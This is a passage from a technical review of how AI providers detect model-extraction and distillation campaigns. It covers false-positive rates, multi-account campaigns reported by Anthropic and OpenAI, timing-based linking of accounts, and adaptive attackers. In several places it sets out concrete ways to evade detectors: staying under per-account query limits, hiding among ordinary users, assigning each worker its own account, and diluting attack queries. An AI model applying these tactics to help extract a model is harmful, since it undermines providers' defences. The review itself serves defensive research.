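Frequent updates solved the problem for 100 accounts but not for 500. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold could become outdated, and recommend recalibrating it regularly on recent benign traffic. That would help, but Khilar's MMD test had a false-positive rate of 11.6 per cent even with such recalibration.

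Shared topics within a week make the problem worse. During an election or exam season, many people ask about the same things, so windows from the same week tend to have similar scores. Khilar set the MMD threshold from eight preceding weeks with 40 windows each. That gives 320 scores, but if all the windows in a week scored alike, only eight would be independent. The threshold would then be roughly the highest of the eight, and a ninth week would exceed it one time in nine, or 11 per cent of the time, even without drift. The closeness to 11.6 per cent may be a coincidence, but the calculation suggests that a longer history would remove some of the false alarms.

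Other scores were less affected. These are the false-positive rates of several detectors on the same weeks, each with a target of 1 per cent.

| Detector | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Two-scale test on a selected group of accounts | 0.7% |
| Fraudar, a search for dense groups of accounts | 2.9% |
| Concentration of all traffic together | 4.1% |
| Separate test of each account | 5.3% |
| MMD test | 11.6% |
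| Share of traffic from the busiest accounts | 14.2% |

Khilar's own two-scale test picks out the accounts that seem most coordinated, then compares how strongly their queries concentrate on a broad topic with how strongly they cluster as near-duplicates. Because the score is a ratio within one group, changes in overall traffic largely cancel out.

Despite its lower false-positive rate, the two-scale test was worse than the MMD test at ranking a campaign of mathematics queries above ordinary traffic, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.94. But the provider has to choose a threshold before the week begins, and a threshold for the MMD test doesn't carry over well from one month to the next.

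### Benign coordination

Khilar uses the term "benign coordination" for the tendency of ordinary users to act alike. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a deadline, or a company may send similar prompts from several accounts. A detector that looks for coordinated groups will find these too. For such a detector, let ψ be a group's score and B the level that the highest-scoring benign group stays below in a share 1 − α of weeks. The detector catches a campaign only if

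ψ(campaign) > B.

If the threshold is lower than B, the provider gets more false alarms than it planned for. B depends only on ordinary traffic, so the provider can estimate it without having seen an attack.

A campaign that behaves exactly like an ordinary group is harder still, because no choice of score can separate the two. Suppose a class has a homework deadline in a share π of weeks, and a campaign's queries look statistically just like the students'. Any test that catches the campaign with probability d will also flag the class with probability d, producing false alarms in at least πd of all weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

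d ≤ α / π.

With a deadline every ten weeks and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the provider can catch the campaign in at most 10 per cent of weeks. If some class has a deadline every week, the limit falls to 1 per cent. The argument requires the group's behaviour to be independent of the rest of the week's traffic. It also covers only evidence in the queries, so the provider could still use payment records or network addresses to tell the students and the attacker apart.

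Khilar simulated the customers of an image classifier to see how much one benign group can affect detection. In some simulations, ten benign accounts sent half their queries to the same narrow region of the input space. These groups were 83 to 159 times as concentrated as independent queries, while the attacks were 26 to 30 times as concentrated. With 100 accounts, one such group per window reduced the detection rate from 100 per cent to zero.

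A provider can miss this problem if it calibrates on queries or accounts mixed at random from different weeks, because the mixing breaks up the benign groups. In the simulation with the strongest benign coordination, thresholds set on randomly mixed accounts gave false-positive rates of 31 per cent for one detector and 100 per cent for another. Thresholds set on whole past windows gave a rate of 0.6 per cent for the full set of detectors.

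Khilar also proposes a way to measure benign coordination. Each account gets a vector describing how its queries differ in topic from the previous four weeks' traffic. Subtracting the average vector removes the week's common drift, and rescaling the vectors to the same length stops very active or narrowly focused users from dominating. The method then calculates the cosine between every pair of vectors, which is 1 when two accounts differ from normal traffic in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

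These cosines form a square table, with zeros on the diagonal so that no account is compared with itself. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the most coordinated accounts move together. For example, if K accounts have a cosine of ρ with one another and 0 with everyone else, the largest eigenvalue is (K − 1)ρ, so ten accounts with a cosine of 0.5 would give 4.5.

Unrelated accounts produce some positive cosines by chance. Khilar therefore shuffles the queries among the accounts, recalculates the largest eigenvalue, and divides the real value by the shuffled one. A ratio of 1 means that users are no more coordinated than chance would produce. The ratio was 1.14 in the 24 weeks used for development and 2.22 in 17 later weeks, or 3.06 in those later weeks with a different text encoder. The false-alarm rate of one of Khilar's detectors rose from zero in the earlier period to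 1.9 per cent in the later one, as expected if coordination among benign users causes false alarms. Two periods are too few to establish that relationship, but the change in the ratio shows that a provider can't measure it once and assume it will stay the same.

### Benchmarks and scripts

Customers often benchmark a model before buying access or switching to a new version. They send hundreds of questions on one subject and collect the answers, much as an extractor would. Khilar simulated honest customers who ran the test questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, from three or ten accounts. For the 17 later weeks, the table compares how often detectors flagged these customers with how often detectors flagged an extraction campaign that sent mathematics queries from 50 accounts.

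| Detector | Extraction, 50 accounts | Benchmark, 10 accounts | Benchmark, 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Two-scale test, accounts selected by cosine | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Same, scoring up to 20 groups | 97% | 97% | 93% |

The detector in the middle row selects accounts from the table of cosines, so it responds most to groups with many members. This makes false alarms less likely for a customer who uses three accounts, but not for one who uses ten.

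Khilar's published false-positive rates do not include these simulated customers. If a customer ran a narrow benchmark once every ten weeks, the two-scale test's weekly false-positive rate would rise from 1.8 to about 10 per cent. A large provider may well have customers running them every week, in which case the alarm would sound almost constantly.

Broad benchmarks caused far fewer false alarms. Runs of MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, set off the two-scale test in only 2 to 7 per cent of the development weeks. But the test also caught only about 1 per cent of extraction campaigns that used Alpaca, a varied collection of generated instructions. Subject matter seems to affect the test more than the purpose of the queries does. Campaigns of GSM8K questions written by people set off the test 94 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for campaigns of generated mathematics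 questions.

The two-scale test would probably flag a firm that sends templated questions on an uncommon subject from several accounts. Khilar had designed the test to pass automated scripts, on the assumption that scripts send many near-duplicates while extractors remove duplicates to avoid wasting queries. In the experiments, however, adding exact repeats to a campaign reduced detection only from 79 to 73 per cent, and the test caught 94 per cent of campaigns that put the same template around every question.

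### From chat logs to API traffic

WildChat is more realistic than random draws from a dataset, but it records people chatting with one service. API customers are often programs that process documents, answer a company's own users or run tests overnight. These programs could make benign coordination much stronger than it is in WildChat, but queries from a program that does the same job every day may drift less than a person's. The MMD test's 11.6 per cent could therefore be too high or too low for an API provider.

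The log also identifies users only by a scrambled IP address. People in the same office or university may appear as one account, while someone using a virtual private network may appear as several. Khilar notes that this could create some of the accounts that look like automated bulk users. Most experiments included only accounts with at least ten queries in a week, which left a few hundred accounts at a time. A large provider would have far more, including many that send few queries.

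Juuti et al., Pal et al., Sadeghzadeh et al., Liu et al. and Khilar all worked without production logs. A provider could supply some of the missing data without publishing any customer's queries. Khilar's code calculates the coordination ratio from text embeddings, account identifiers and the week of each query, so the provider could run it internally and release only the weekly ratios.

Production logs would have a complication of their own, because some of the accounts might belong to attackers nobody has noticed. That would not prevent a provider from estimating the false-positive rate. If a share π of accounts are attackers, the detector catches a share d of them, and a share a of all accounts raise an alarm, then the false-positive rate is

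f = (a − πd) / (1 − π).

If a detector flags a fraction a of all accounts, and a fraction π of accounts belong to attackers, the false-positive rate cannot exceed a / (1 − π), which is almost equal to a when attackers are rare. Suppose a detector flags 0.3 per cent of a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Whether it catches all of the attackers or none, the false-positive rate lies between 0.29 and 0.30 per cent. The provider could therefore publish a close upper limit on the false-positive rate by counting the flagged accounts.

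## Campaigns spread over many accounts

PRADA, SEAT, HODA and VarDetect each score one account at a time, but an attacker can open many. Suppose training a surrogate takes 50,000 answers, as in Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' full attacks, and the provider closes every account at its hundredth query. If the provider can't link the accounts, the attacker can switch to a new one after each closure and needs about 500 in total. An attacker who knows that HODA tests at query 100 can stop using each account after 99 queries and collect all the answers from 506 accounts without raising an alarm.

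An evaluation of single accounts would still give this detector an excellent score. A Knockoff attacker can train a CIFAR-10 surrogate to about 17 per cent accuracy with the answers from one account, and to about 80 per cent with the answers from all 500. Delay per account therefore determines how many accounts the attacker needs, but is a poor measure of how much of the model the attacker can copy. For a whole campaign, the equivalent of detection delay is the total number of queries its accounts have sent by the time the provider stops the last one.

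A provider that can trace all of the attacker's accounts from the first alarm may still stop the campaign too late. The campaign ends at query 100 if the attacker uses the accounts one after another, but if all 500 are used in parallel, the accounts reach their hundredth queries at about the same time, and the attacker already has all 50,000 answers.

### What an account costs

Let N be the attacker's budget, T the number of queries each account gets through, c the price of a query and a the price of an account. The campaign costs

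Nc + (N/T)a,

so the detector multiplies the attacker's bill by 1 + a/(cT). At a tenth of a cent per query, 50,000 queries cost $50. If an account costs $1 to set up, 500 of them add $500 and the bill rises elevenfold. If an account costs ten cents, the bill only doubles. The detector and its delay are the same in both cases, so an evaluation that leaves out the price of accounts can't say how much protection the delay buys.

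Zhang, Chen and Wagner used a ratio of this kind to judge SEAT, which cancels the accounts it detects. They reported that it made extraction 3.8 to 16 times as expensive, even for attackers who adapted to it. At the query price above, those ratios would correspond to accounts costing 28 cents and $1.50. But the ratio is hard to interpret without the original cost of extraction. Sixteen times $50 is $800, still well below the $2,000 or more that Shafran and colleagues estimated it would cost to have people label CIFAR-10.

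The attacker also has to get new accounts quickly enough. If each account is caught after T queries, a campaign that sends V queries a day uses up V/T accounts a day, so a short detection delay can slow a large campaign even when each account is cheap.

### Campaigns that providers have reported

Real campaigns have been much larger than the simulated ones. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed this traffic to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Seven months later, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven labs based in China. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) covered a July campaign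 against OpenAI's models. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published counts, several of which are lower bounds.

| Campaign, as the provider attributed it | Period counted | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | up to February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba | busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
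| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

In two of these campaigns, the average account sent fewer than 100 queries in the period counted, too few for PRADA or HODA to test it. At the other extreme, Zhipu's accounts sent enough queries for almost any per-account detector to classify them.

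Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than 23 million from Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. If Anthropic had closed every account at its hundredth query, Alibaba would have needed about 1.5 million accounts. Its first pool held nearly 5,000 accounts, so unless Alibaba replaced its accounts hundreds of times over, they must have lasted far longer than 100 queries each.

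The Alibaba campaign had more than 3,500 accounts in use at its peak. Khilar describes the whole campaign as running through that many, but the total must have been higher because the first pool alone was larger. Dividing 151 million by 3,500 would therefore overstate what each account sent.

Other disclosures give less detail. Khilar cites a Google report of a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in campaigns going back to at least late 2024. These figures are too coarse to estimate an attacker's budget or a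 detection delay.

In some cases, the developer training the student model sends no queries to the provider. Anthropic reported that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. A detector monitoring such traffic analyzes requests from people who only want answers.

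### Linking the accounts and stopping them

Anthropic and OpenAI linked accounts largely through evidence that the academic detectors don't use. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the signs in the February case were identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic attributed a campaign to MiniMax through request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. By September, Anthropic was using metadata to find accounts run by the same proxy service, a business that resells access. It tried to trace these accounts to one organisation before acting against them together.

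An unusual feature shared across prompts can also link the accounts that sent them. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt and transcribe it. Ordinary customers have little reason to do that, so a few such prompts may be enough to identify an account. This probably explains how OpenAI could pick out 4,000 users who had each sent four matching prompts, far too few for a test based on the overall mix of queries.

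The published dates allow only rough estimates of delay. Johnson reports that OpenAI spotted low-level activity on 1 July, saw it surge on 24 and 25 July, and fully disrupted the campaign on 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. By these dates, disruption came 27 days after the first activity. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* refers to the "earliest observed activity", which investigators may have found later by searching old logs. If so, 27 days is the campaign's known length, and the time from first alarm to disruption could be much shorter.

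Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active and before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still involved over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The periods of 10 to 20 days in the September report are those over which activity was counted, so they don't show when Anthropic first noticed each campaign.

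Bans did not always end a campaign. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and one proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once while mixing unrelated requests into the traffic. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. According to Khilar's summary, the US advisory describes software that automatically switches routes when one fails.

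Neither Anthropic's September report nor Johnson's account of OpenAI's disclosure gives a false-positive rate. OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity it found was related, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot. Some of the 15,000 suspicious users could therefore have been unconnected to that cluster, or innocent, and the published figures don't allow an estimate of how many.

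### Two-hour bans and a rate below 0.1 per cent

Anthropic published a false-positive rate in October 2026, but reports differ on what it measures. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) says that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts involved in distillation, some less than two hours after they began, and that its two-stage classifier for blocking attempts to extract reasoning had a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Khilar applies the same rate to the account bans. If the rate is per request, a customer who sends 1,000 requests could have up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming independent errors. If it is per account, the provider would wrongly ban at most 1,000 of every million innocent customers.

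A wrongful block also costs the customer money. 许 reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent.

The two-hour figure measures delay in time, so its usefulness depends on how fast the attacker sends requests. At the average rate of Alibaba's busiest day, an account would send about 71 exchanges in two hours. If every account lasted only that long, the attacker would need about 42,000 new accounts a day to sustain nearly 3 million daily exchanges, and the first pool of nearly 5,000 would run out in under three hours. Bans this fast could stop such a campaign by exhausting its supply of accounts. They would have less effect on Moonshot's relay, whose average account sent fewer than six requests a day, unless the provider could recognise it from one or two requests. An attacker could also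 send faster to collect more answers before the ban.

### How Anthropic measured its 90 to 99 per cent reduction

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. Reasoning tokens make up the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, so the measure is narrower than all the answers an attacker receives.

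Measures other than detection may have caused much of the reduction. According to 许, new API accounts can no longer edit the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and a model's reasoning is available only to the organisation that requested it. These restrictions apply to every affected customer, whether or not a detector raises an alarm. The classifier blocks further attempts, and accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. A before-and-after comparison combines the effects of the restrictions, the classifier and the usage limits with any change in how hard attackers were trying.

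The comparison also depends on recognising who is a distiller. Let E₀ and E₁ be the true amounts extracted before and after the change, and let s₀ and s₁ be the shares of those amounts that the provider attributes to distillers. The measured ratio is

s₁E₁ / (s₀E₀).

If the provider recognises the same share of extraction in both periods, the ratio is correct even though it misses some attackers. But new defences encourage attackers to disguise themselves, which can lower that share. In a hypothetical case where true extraction halved while the recognised share fell from 80 to 16 per cent, the measured ratio would be 0.1, and the provider would report a 90 per cent reduction instead of 50 per cent. The provider could check for this error by running its own disguised campaigns in both periods to estimate its recognition rate.

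Some attackers may have moved to another model. In an earlier case, Anthropic saw Zhipu give up on Claude Fable, whose safeguards had degraded Zhipu's attempts to extract hacking skills, and switch to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic's count would fall if an attacker left Claude altogether, even though the student model could still acquire the skills elsewhere.

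It is also unclear how much a student's performance drops when its developer gets fewer reasoning tokens. 许 reports Anthropic's own test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the tasks, and one trained on summaries of it solved 71.8 per cent. If an attacker can still collect the same number of summaries, blocking every full trace would lower the student's score by 8.6 points. Comparing that loss with the total gain from distillation would require the student's score before distillation.

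Gains also don't shrink in proportion to the data. Khilar's weaker student kept 47 per cent of its improvement when its training set fell from 10,000 answers to 1,000. For a campaign the size of Alibaba's, a tenth of the data would be 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as in all three campaigns in the February disclosure, and a hundredth would be 1.5 million. The provider's claim would be much stronger if it could show which end of its range applies.

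### Looking for a campaign in mixed traffic

A provider can test its traffic as a whole, ignoring which account sent each query. Liu and colleagues' MMD test does this when its window mixes queries from many accounts. Its detection rate was 59.0 per cent when the attacker sent 5 per cent of the queries in a window, and 93.7 per cent when the attacker sent 10 per cent, or 150 of 1,500. The score is the same whether one account sent all 150 queries or 150 accounts sent one each.

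However, the alarm doesn't identify the attacker's accounts. When attack queries make up 10 per cent of a window, the rest come from other customers, so the provider needs another way to decide whom to investigate. Liu and colleagues' experiment also mixed queries directly, without modelling accounts that each have their own habits.

A real campaign's share of traffic may be much lower than 5 per cent. If a provider answers a billion requests a day, even Alibaba's peak would be only 0.3 per cent of its traffic. The MMD signal grows with the square of the share, so it would be about 280 times weaker than at 5 per cent, and the detector would need a window of roughly 420,000 queries. The provider would receive that many in less than a minute. The difficulty would be drift, because large windows are also more sensitive to it.

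### Fifty accounts in real weekly traffic

In Khilar's tests on WildChat, 50 colluding accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones. Each colluder sent about 33 queries a week, matching the volume of a typical ordinary account so that none stood out by its activity. A detection counted only if the detector raised an alarm with the campaign present and stayed silent on the same window without it. Otherwise, detectors with many false alarms would get credit for alarms they would have raised anyway.

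Khilar wrote down 13 predictions, froze the detectors designed on the development weeks and ran them once on the 17 later weeks. The topics and initial thresholds came only from the 31 weeks before the test period. The table gives weekly detection rates for a campaign of generated mathematics questions, with false-positive rates in brackets, all in per cent. The target false-positive rate was 1 per cent. The second row repeats the first with a different text encoder.

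| Population | Two-scale test | Accounts selected by cosine | Same, scoring up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64–252 accounts | 86 (1.8) | 100 (1.9) | 97 (1.9) |
| Same, second encoder | 86 (1.3) | 100 (0.3) | 100 (0.0) |
| Whole weeks, 260–469 accounts | 90 (1.0) | 100 (0.5) | 100 (2.5) |

Testing each account separately detected at most 1 per cent of campaigns in the development weeks, even with a false-positive rate of 5.3 per cent. Khilar also tried Higher Criticism, which looks for an excess of mildly unusual accounts across the whole population. It did no better, and it raised false alarms in 7.5 per cent of benign windows. Some ordinary accounts, like those in the campaigns, ask 33 questions on one subject in a week, so neither test could easily distinguish the two. The successful detectors relied on the campaign accounts' queries departing from ordinary traffic in the same direction.

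Freezing the detectors makes these results more credible than the development figures, but 17 weeks is a small sample. A detector that catches a campaign in all 17 could still have a true detection rate as low as 84 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The results with the second encoder are weaker confirmation than they look because its developers started from the first encoder, MiniLM.

On the development weeks, the two-scale test caught 93 per cent of mathematics campaigns but 62 per cent of campaigns that sent generated programming problems. The MMD test caught 60 and 32 per cent respectively. Anthropic reported that the real campaigns mostly sought coding, tool use and reasoning, so the programming results may better indicate how the tests would perform on real campaigns. When the attacker sent a narrow cluster of real users' prompts, the two-scale test caught only 12 per cent of campaigns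 and the MMD test caught 27 per cent.

After an alarm, the provider still has to find most of the attacker's accounts. The groups that the two-scale test flagged in the smaller populations contained 12 to 31 per cent of the colluders. Banning those six to fifteen of the fifty colluding accounts would leave at least 35, which could make up the lost traffic by each sending up to about 43 per cent more.

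### When the attacker is a small share of the accounts

In the 17-week test, the attacker controlled between 11 and about 50 per cent of the accounts in each population. By comparison, an attacker with 50 accounts among 100,000 would control 0.05 per cent. When Khilar lowered the share to between 0.4 and 2.5 per cent, in populations of 1,000 and 2,500 accounts, no detector achieved useful detection at a tolerable false-positive rate.

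To find out why, Khilar built larger populations by pooling accounts from different weeks of the year. As the attacker's share fell from 20 to 0.5 per cent, the two-scale test's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to zero. But when Khilar gave the test the true list of colluders, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size. The traffic still contained the evidence, but the step that selects suspicious accounts was picking the wrong ones.

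Scoring up to 20 groups solved the selection problem. This version caught 93 to 100 per cent of campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but only with thresholds set on attack-free versions of the test weeks, which a provider wouldn't have in practice. With thresholds set in advance, its lowest false-positive rate was 5 per cent instead of the intended 1 per cent. The pooled populations probably also made detection too easy, since accounts from different weeks don't share the same deadlines and news.

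Even the largest reported campaigns may fall below these shares. The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure would be 2.5 per cent of a provider's accounts only if the provider had fewer than a million. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year, which suggests that it has far more than that. A provider can raise the share by testing a narrower population, such as recently opened accounts that connect through the same hosting companies. This approach depends on metadata, and Khilar deliberately assumed in his experiments that the attacker had removed all useful metadata.

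Detectors work better when they combine metadata with queries. When Khilar supplied 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts as a starting point, as a payment investigation might, query similarity identified 96 to 100 per cent of all the colluders. This result also relied on thresholds from the test weeks and on knowing how many accounts the campaign had.

Khilar also derives how many accounts could hide by posing as ordinary users interested in the target subject. Suppose a share q of A benign accounts are such users. Their weekly number varies with a standard deviation of about √[Aq(1 − q)] if the accounts are independent. The attacker's K accounts raise it by about K(1 − q). If the provider watches for w weeks and tolerates a chance α of a false alarm, the rise becomes detectable at around

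K = √{2Aq ln(1/α) / [w(1 − q)]}.

In WildChat, q for mathematics was 0.25 per cent. Among 100,000 accounts, about 250 would be ordinary mathematics users, with a standard deviation of 16. Over twelve weeks at an α of 1 per cent, the attacker can hide at most about 14 colluding accounts. This limit grows with the square root of the population, so an attacker could hide ten times as many accounts among a hundred times as many customers. The formula assumes that the provider can classify every account and that customers act independently. If students arrive in groups, the weekly number of mathematics users varies more and the attacker can hide more accounts.

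### Finding the rest of a campaign from its timing

Software that divides queries among accounts may leave traces in the timing of its requests. Khilar uses "dispatcher" for the part that chooses an account for each request. In a common arrangement, a few workers share a list of accounts. Each worker sends a request, waits for the full answer, then sends the next request from another account on the list. The provider records when each request arrives and when its answer ends, and can ignore what the request is about.

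Imagine eight workers sharing forty accounts. The accounts take turns, because no more than eight requests can be in progress at once. If Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i, and N is the total over all forty, the occupancy ratio is

R = variance of N / sum of the variances of the Xᵢ.

R is about 1 for independent customers. If an attacker's workers pick accounts at random and each spends three quarters of the time waiting for an answer, the total varies much less than the individual accounts would suggest, and R is about 0.25. If the workers instead cycle through the attacker's list of accounts in order, neighbouring accounts tend to be busy at overlapping times, so the provider can also reconstruct the order of the list.

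Khilar used these patterns mainly to find the rest of a campaign's pool of accounts after some had been flagged. Given 20 per cent of the pool, the method ranked other accounts by how closely their timing matched that of the known members. Within 20 minutes, it distinguished the remaining members from unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for several kinds of pool. Khilar tested the method on 742 accounts on a live system set up for the study. Khilar also inserted pools into logs from Chutes, a commercial service, and tested the method against between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts.

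With an AUC of 0.92, the average campaign account would rank below about 240 of every 3,000 innocent accounts. Such a ranking could help an investigator decide where to look first, but it would be a poor list for automatic bans. With an AUC near 1.00, almost no innocent accounts would rank above the campaign accounts.

The 20 minutes start only after another detector has supplied the first accounts. If a weekly content test has to find them, the total delay is still at least a week. The two-scale test finds 12 to 31 per cent of colluders, so it would sometimes supply less than the 20 per cent used in these experiments.

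Slow campaigns would also give the method little data. Eight workers who each complete a request every four seconds would send 2,400 in 20 minutes, or 60 per account across forty accounts. In the same time, Moonshot's relay, at its average rate, would send only about 420 requests from all 5,380 accounts, so most accounts would send nothing and the provider would have to watch for days.

On the Chutes logs, the detectors flagged at most 4 per cent of random groups of accounts and correctly classified 10 of 11 inserted pools. That false-positive rate may be acceptable for checking one suspicious group, but could produce 40 false alarms if a provider checked a thousand. The detectors also found two real pools, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members had sent nearly identical numbers of requests. Khilar found one of them only on a second search after the planned test.

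A search of all accounts, with no initial suspects, failed to find the rotating pools that Khilar had inserted in those logs. In theory, the observation time such a search needs is proportional to the number of accounts and inversely proportional to the square of the pattern's strength. Khilar had to refit a constant in this law to match the noise in real traffic.

Attackers can change their timing to avoid detection, but this may reduce throughput, depending on the provider's limits. Random waits of up to 30 seconds did not hide a rotating dispatcher, but assigning each worker its own account did, because the accounts then behave independently. Throughput did not fall when each account had a generous quota. When quotas were tight and the attacker could run few workers at once, it dropped to between 55 and 61 per cent.

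### Experiments on suspicious accounts

The provider can also look for links between accounts by changing its own service slightly. In one of Khilar's tests, the provider flips a secret coin for each request and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by a fraction of a second. If a worker waits for that answer before sending its next request on another account, that request is delayed too. The provider can then link the two accounts by comparing the timing of the second account's requests after heads and after tails. Because the provider generated the coin flips, it can calculate the false-alarm probability exactly, without a long history of benign traffic.

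A stronger intervention is to slow down a flagged group in randomly chosen periods and check whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this caught every campaign that reassigned its work. But with one period a week, the twelve periods in the test take almost three months, and each one slows service for any honest customer in the group.

Both experiments detect accounts that share software or a queue of work, but honest companies also have such accounts. An honest company that switched to a spare account when one slowed down set off the slowdown test in 82 to 98 per cent of runs. Khilar's timing experiments included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts and showed the same pattern as an attacker's pool.

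## Adaptive attackers: what tests have found

An adaptive attacker changes the queries in response to the detector. Interpreting a test with such an attacker requires knowing what the attacker knows about the detector, what feedback the attacker gets, and what the attacker is trying to preserve. The last is easy to overlook. An attacker can evade a detector by sending only ordinary queries, but also wants a good surrogate. A sensible attacker chooses the attack that gives the highest capability at alarm, even if the detector eventually catches it. Such an attack may be the best choice if the surrogate learns fast enough before then.

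The developers of PRADA, VarDetect, HODA and the MMD test each tried one adaptive attack on their own detector, and Khilar tried several. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also tested their detector, ADD, against adaptive attack in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*. For each class, ADD measures how much the average and spread of the target model's internal features differ between an account's latest queries and the training images. When the score is too high, the provider keeps the account open but answers with random labels. The detector and this response together are called D-ADD.

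| Detector tested | What the attacker has | Surrogate trained on the evading queries? |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | The algorithm and its threshold | No |
| VarDetect, diluted attack | Knowledge that it scores recent queries, and some ordinary images | No |
| VarDetect, altered images | Full access to its encoder | No |
| HODA | 1,000 ordinary images | No |
| ADD | Up to 5,000 ordinary images | Yes |
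| MMD test | A way to estimate which queries look ordinary | Yes |
| Khilar's detectors | Their design, and a pool of real users' prompts | Yes, for most attacks |

In all seven rows, the people who built the detector also designed the attack. None of these attackers watches for bans and adapts to them, as Alibaba did when it moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

### Ordinary queries as cover

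The simplest adaptation is to mix in queries that make the stream look like ordinary use. Juuti and colleagues calculated how many extra queries an attacker would need to keep the distances PRADA measures between queries close to a bell curve.

| Target and attack | Original queries | Extra queries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Jacobian-based | 1,600 | 14,274 | 890% |
| Digits, T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 300% |
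| Digits, line search | 10,000 | 79,980 | 800% |
| Signs, Jacobian-based | 6,680 | 41,160 | 620% |
| Signs, T-RND | 6,680 | 19,986 | 300% |
| Signs, COLOR | 6,680 | 39,972 | 600% |
| Signs, line search | 10,000 | 99,990 | 1,000% |

The percentages are large because the original attacks used few queries. At a tenth of a cent per query, the extra queries for the Jacobian-based attack on digits would cost $14, and those in the most expensive row would cost $100. Even with the extra queries, the digit attack uses fewer than 16,000, compared with the 102,400 that Juuti and colleagues allowed when they measured surrogates. The increase would matter more to an attacker who pays more per query or faces a daily limit.

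Juuti and colleagues call these figures an estimated lower bound because they calculated which distances the attacker needed without making images that produce those distances. Several simple methods they tried for making such images failed. But the bound applies only to attackers who add useless queries. At lower thresholds, T-RND evaded PRADA on traffic signs with no extra queries.

Pal and colleagues diluted their attacks on VarDetect with ordinary images. When 15 per cent of the queries were malicious, VarDetect caught every attack except the one that sent photographs to the traffic-sign classifier, which it caught when the share was 25 per cent. Attackers of the clothing classifier escaped detection when only 5 per cent of their queries were malicious. The paper gives the threshold for this test as 0.25 in the main text and 0.5 in the appendix, and at 0.25 VarDetect also flagged some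 honest customers.

The same paper puts the attacker's overhead at 4 to 6.67 times, which corresponds to malicious shares of 25 and 15 per cent. But VarDetect caught nearly all the attackers at those shares, so escaping detection must usually take a higher overhead. At a share of 5 per cent, the overhead is 20 times, so an attack that needs 50,000 malicious queries would take a million in total and cost $1,000 instead of $50.

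HODA still detected most attacks at higher dilution. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 ordinary images, which made up as much as 90 per cent of the stream and were repeated once they ran out. Detection rates rose as HODA examined longer sequences, and became high for every attack except the Knockoff attacks on CIFAR-10 at 90 per cent. The researchers expect longer sequences to help there too, but their dataset was too small to test more than 4,000 queries. At that length, the stream contains 400 attack queries and 3,600 ordinary ones, so each ordinary image appears 3.6 times on average. A simple check for repeated images might catch this attacker even if HODA did not.

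They did not test an attacker without ordinary images. They argue that such an attacker can't tell which images are easy for the target, and that easy images are rare outside the target's own kind of data. The first claim is doubtful, because they also cite research showing that different networks learn images in a similar order, so an attacker's own network might give a rough idea of what is easy for the target.

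### Cover queries that also teach

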